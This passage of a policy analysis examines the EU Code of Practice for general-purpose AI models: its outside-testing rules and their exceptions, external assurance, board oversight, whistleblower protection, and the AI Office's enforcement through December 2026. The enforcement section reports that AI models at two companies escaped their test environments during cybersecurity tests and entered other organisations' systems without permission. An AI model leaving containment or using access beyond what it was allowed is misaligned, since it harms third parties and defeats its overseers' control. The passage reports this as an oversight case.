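The signatories also asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the Office as a whole, which they compared with the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. This request mattered for independent oversight because, even if companies hired outside assessors, officials would have to read the results and recognise a poor assessment. The Commission has since met only part of the request. In 2026, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 people, with over 40 in the safety unit, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July of that year, *Brussels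 responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a further team of 38.

Five days after the letter, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been a principal adviser and, earlier, the director responsible for fundamental rights. Oueslati, who co-wrote interface's statement, was a senior associate at The Future Society. They thought some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which allowed those companies to demand changes by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February, months before the final text, that it would not sign.

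They proposed that the Commission adopt the Code without the companies' signatures if necessary, "potentially in a more rigorous version". The measures would then become the official benchmark for complying with the Act, and companies selling in Europe would have to meet the Act's requirements whether or not they signed. Laura Caroli had taken nearly the opposite view of the second draft, warning that a code made against industry would have no legitimacy. The two positions differ on how much signatures matter. If the AI Office can enforce the Act just as well against companies that don't sign, the chairs had little reason to concede on outside testing. But the Office would have to examine each of those companies' alternative methods separately, and it did not have the staff to do so.

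Caroli was more critical by July. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, she and Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the Code had "already been substantially weakened" (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). They were arguing mainly against a campaign for delay. On 3 July, the heads of 46 large European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, days after 33 founders and investors had called the Code incomplete. Caroli and Uuk replied that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry's best practice.

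They called the provider-only workshops understandable, since companies would have to carry out the measures, but complained that civil society had been given no equivalent. BEUC's thanks for the March workshop show that the chairs met civil society separately at least once, though this was while the third draft was still open for comment. The participating groups got an overview of the final text at the closing plenary on 3 July, with no further round in which to ask for changes.

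## The final text of July 2025, the groups' verdicts and the first period of enforcement

On 10 July 2025, a week after the closing plenary, the European Commission published the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, made outside testing the rule, with two exceptions. It also brought back the board committee and the internal audit team, which the third draft's commitments had not mentioned. Companies still had to arrange external assurance only "as appropriate".

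### Outside testing as the default

The second draft required outside testers only if a company could not rule out a new risk or lacked the expertise to assess it. Appendix 3.5 of the final text instead requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if they searched for evaluators and could not appoint any.

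To claim that a model is similarly safe, the company compares it with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model qualifies only if it does not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Campos gave the obvious example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller related ones. The company can concentrate on the large one, which makes sense when evaluators are scarce.

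The company must also know the reference model well. Under the second draft, Northlake could have cited a rival's model that it had seen only from the outside, which is now much harder. But the reference model need not have been tested by outsiders, so Northlake could release a series of models, each similar to the last, without outsiders examining any of them. The risk is limited because a materially more dangerous model would not qualify. ALLAI called both exceptions problematic, arguing that even models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. The condition about new ways to cause harm partly addresses this objection, although the company decides whether its model meets that condition.

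Evaluators get better terms than in any earlier draft. The chairs suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Northlake would struggle to defend giving its testers three days with the ordinary public interface. Evaluators also keep control over publishing their findings, which the companies had opposed in their joint paper on the second draft.

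The Glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. It sets no limit on fees. A laboratory that earns a twentieth of its income from Northlake would probably pass, and one that earns most of its income there probably would not, but the Code doesn't say where between them the line falls. Northlake also chooses its own evaluator and only has to explain the choice in its Model Report. CAIDP and interface had wanted official accreditation, but there is none. Campos warned that evaluators have little bargaining power because a company can stop working with one that is too critical. He expected the Code to reduce this problem but not solve it.

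Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe". Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. The companies kept the option of providing access through an API, as they had asked, but did not get a veto over results.

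Most groups welcomed the requirement for outside testing. Henry Papadatos, the SaferAI managing director who wrote the AI Frontiers article on the final text, said the requirement addressed old concerns about companies "grading their own homework", though he quoted it without its exceptions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, also approved in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. It asked for more detailed guidance in later versions and for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators", so it evidently thought the promise not to retaliate was too weak.

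In *From Code to Compliance*, written for interface, Soder and Prović (2025) were more reserved, saying that signatories would conduct external evaluations "under specific circumstances". The code requires these evaluations unless an exception applies, so the phrase understates the rule, but it may prove accurate if companies use the exceptions often. Soder had argued in March for outside assessment of every systemic-risk model. Prović worked at the AI Office, so the paper's assessment is not fully independent.

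### A search that finds nobody

Suppose Northlake plans to launch a new model in September. On 1 June, it opens a public call for a laboratory to test whether the model helps people make dangerous pathogens. It keeps the call open for 20 business days, which the chairs give as an example of a sufficient search. Two laboratories apply, but Northlake rejects one because it has never evaluated an AI model and the other because it cannot keep the material secure.

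Northlake may now rely on its own tests, but it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its Framework requires a filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, and its testers measure 99.3 percent. If Northlake thinks this measurement could be off by half a percentage point, the true figure might be 98.8 percent, and the company must improve the filter before launching. If it thinks the error is at most a tenth of a point, it can launch as planned. The Code requires an appropriate safety margin but doesn't specify its size, so the failed search could delay the launch or have no effect on it.

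In its Model Report, Northlake must justify the lack of an outside evaluator. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of the launch, but Northlake does not need the Office's approval to launch. After the launch, Northlake must still offer evaluators access under Measure 3.5, which has no exception for companies that could not find an outside evaluator.

A company could most easily abuse the exception through the call itself, by setting requirements that hardly anyone meets. The same was possible under interface's similar proposal in March. The chairs also did not say how much the company should offer to pay.

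### External assurance, if appropriate

Measure 8.1 calls for "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" that a company's risk management is adequate. The Glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. If Northlake's internal auditors could not judge its safeguards against pathogens, it would arguably have to bring in outsiders who could. But Northlake would first decide for itself whether it needed them, and the AI Office would have to know enough to dispute that decision.

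The chairs did not say how often external assurance should happen or what standard auditors should apply. The Glossary's test of independence covers the phrase "independent external", but Measure 8.1 uses only the word "external" for assurance, so it is unclear whether auditors must meet the same test as evaluators. By contrast, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

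The Code does require an internal version of such an audit. At least every 12 months, a signatory must assess whether its Framework is adequate and whether it has followed that Framework, listing any breaches and the reasons for them. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think a safeguard has become materially less effective, as Northlake would after loosening its filter. But someone at Northlake would have to report the change, and the company's own staff could carry out the assessment.

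The groups said little about this demand in their published verdicts. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) wrongly credits the Code with requiring "third-party audits" of high-risk models. The human rights organisation also regretted the lack of a "more robust third‑party evaluation requirement", so its position is unclear. Partnership on AI described independent evaluations as part of an "assurance ecosystem" but asked for better evaluations, not audits of companies. Papadatos did not discuss external assurance, and ALLAI's criticism was about the exceptions for outside testing.

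### Who answers for risk at the top

Under Commitment 8, signatories define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities:

- Oversight: supervising how the company assesses and mitigates risk.
- Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents.
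- Support and monitoring: helping the risk owners and checking their work.
- Assurance: telling the supervisory directors, or another suitable independent body, whether the risk management is adequate.

Companies can divide these responsibilities to suit their structure, but the chairs also described an arrangement they presume to be sufficient. At Northlake, a risk or audit committee of supervisory directors would oversee the system. The heads of research and product would own the risks their work creates. A Chief Risk Officer, or another executive with no responsibility for research or products, would do the monitoring. A head of internal audit, supported by a team, would provide assurance. Small firms can manage with one director for oversight and periodic reviews by the supervisory directors.

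This is close to the Three Lines arrangement in the second draft's preliminary indicators, but it has more force. A company that follows it can expect the AI Office to accept it, while one that uses a different arrangement must be ready to show that its responsibilities are just as clear.

The main weakness is that another "suitable independent body", such as a council, can replace the directors' committee. The Glossary does not define the term. A council of outside scientists might understand pathogens better than Northlake's directors do, and care less about the launch date. But directors can usually remove an executive who ignores them, while a council may only be able to advise. Measure 8.1 does not require the body to have any power over the executives.

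Campos called this part of the Code the biggest change from existing practice and was surprised by how far it went. He said that it "mandates" a risk oversight committee focused solely on these risks. That overstates the requirement, because the committee is part of an arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient, and it can be an ordinary audit committee. He also compared the committee to OpenAI's safety advisory group, but that group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, so it would be a poor substitute for supervisory directors.

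ALLAI praised the internal governance commitments for defining responsibilities throughout the company and providing the resources to carry them out, but did not comment on the board committee. Soder and Prović described the same duties without judging them. Papadatos, Partnership on AI and WITNESS welcomed the Code without addressing boards. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Future of Life Institute's website on the Act, described organisational accountability as "key" but did not assess whether the new rules were strong enough. No separate verdict from the Institute on the final text has been found.

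Outsiders cannot easily tell how well signatories carry out these commitments. Each Framework must describe who is responsible for what, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. In August 2025, Campos thought that OpenAI's framework, unlike most others, already contained much of what Measure 8.1 describes, but he was unsure whether OpenAI had put it into practice properly.

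### Risk culture and whistleblowers

Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and lists seven examples of indicators. An outsider could check several of them, such as whether anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, or whether records show that managers acted on internal reports. Other indicators are that leaders explain the Framework to staff and that incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Northlake could therefore ask its employees whether they would report a loosened filter, and change the bonus that rewards an early launch. Because the indicators are only examples, a company could fail on one and still argue that its culture was healthy.

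This approach weakened whistleblower protection the most, reducing the third draft's separate commitment on retaliation to one of the seven examples. Campos called the loss of whistleblower requirements one of the Code's biggest failures. He guessed that one of the biggest companies had pushed for the cut, but said he was not sure. He also said the passage on culture had become "much weaker" than the original and that he could not see how anyone would enforce it.

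ALLAI was more positive and listed the commitment to a strong risk culture among the Code's strengths. Soder and Prović pointed out that the EU's existing whistleblower directive probably would not protect employees in the United States, where many of the largest providers are based. The chairs acknowledged a gap in the law in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for anonymous reports that gives whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do.

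### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

An auditor or evaluator at Northlake would compare its results with a limit Northlake had set. Papadatos wanted regulators to set explicit limits eventually, as American aviation authorities do for catastrophic failures, but accepted that the science was not ready. ALLAI still objected to letting companies decide at all, and wanted any provider that releases a model despite a systemic risk to show how the model benefits the public.

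Companies must define their limits in advance, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, saw as some protection because they could not then adjust them to suit a launch. This is too optimistic, because the Code still lets a company update its Framework. Campos recounted that Anthropic had narrowed one of its security standards ten days before releasing a model, so that the standard no longer covered insider threats. Under the Code, a company that updates its Framework must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, so the Office would at least see the change and could ask about its timing.

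Some of the Act's negotiators were unhappy with the final text. Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had co-led its work on the Act, complained that public transparency measures had been removed at the last minute and that provisions on assessing and mitigating risk had been weakened. According to the IAPP, they asked how the Commission had safeguarded due process when most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft and Parliament had not been consulted. In a separate statement, Benifei said negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code". The IAPP's account does not mention boards or outside assurance. The trade association CCIA still found the Code too prescriptive, although it acknowledged the safety measures had become simpler.

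### Enforcement to December 2026

For its first year, the Code relied largely on companies' cooperation. The AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have a further year, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explained in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026). Its power to evaluate models matters most for independent testing, because the company does not choose the evaluator.

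The Commission has few people to do this work. Days before the powers took effect, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The chairs had backed the June 2025 letter's call for a much larger safety unit. The Office still started quickly, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

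Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena argued that access alone would not be enough, because companies still partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would make companies' Frameworks easier to compare, but would not stop a company from openly setting a weak limit.

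Incidents at two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, were the first serious test of the new powers. In summer 2026, both companies disclosed that models had left their test environments during cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The AI Office asked both companies for more information in October. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

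Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed whether the Act covers what happened. Papadatos had warned in July 2025 that models used only inside a company fell outside the Code, and ALLAI had warned that the risks of such models could "escape" through inadequate safety protocols. The Code contains relevant measures, including isolated test environments and a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the companies could dispute whether these applied.

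These incidents are a better argument for external assurance than for more outside testing of models. An outside laboratory might have confirmed that the models were good at hacking, which the companies were already testing. The failure was in containing the tests. An auditor of the companies' risk management would have had reason to examine that containment, though it is unclear whether the auditor would have found the weakness in time.

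Civil society groups have since concentrated on enforcement. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. By late November, groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At its meeting on 16 November, the AI Act Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office as one of its two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial views. The AI Office updated the forum on its enforcement work at the same meeting.
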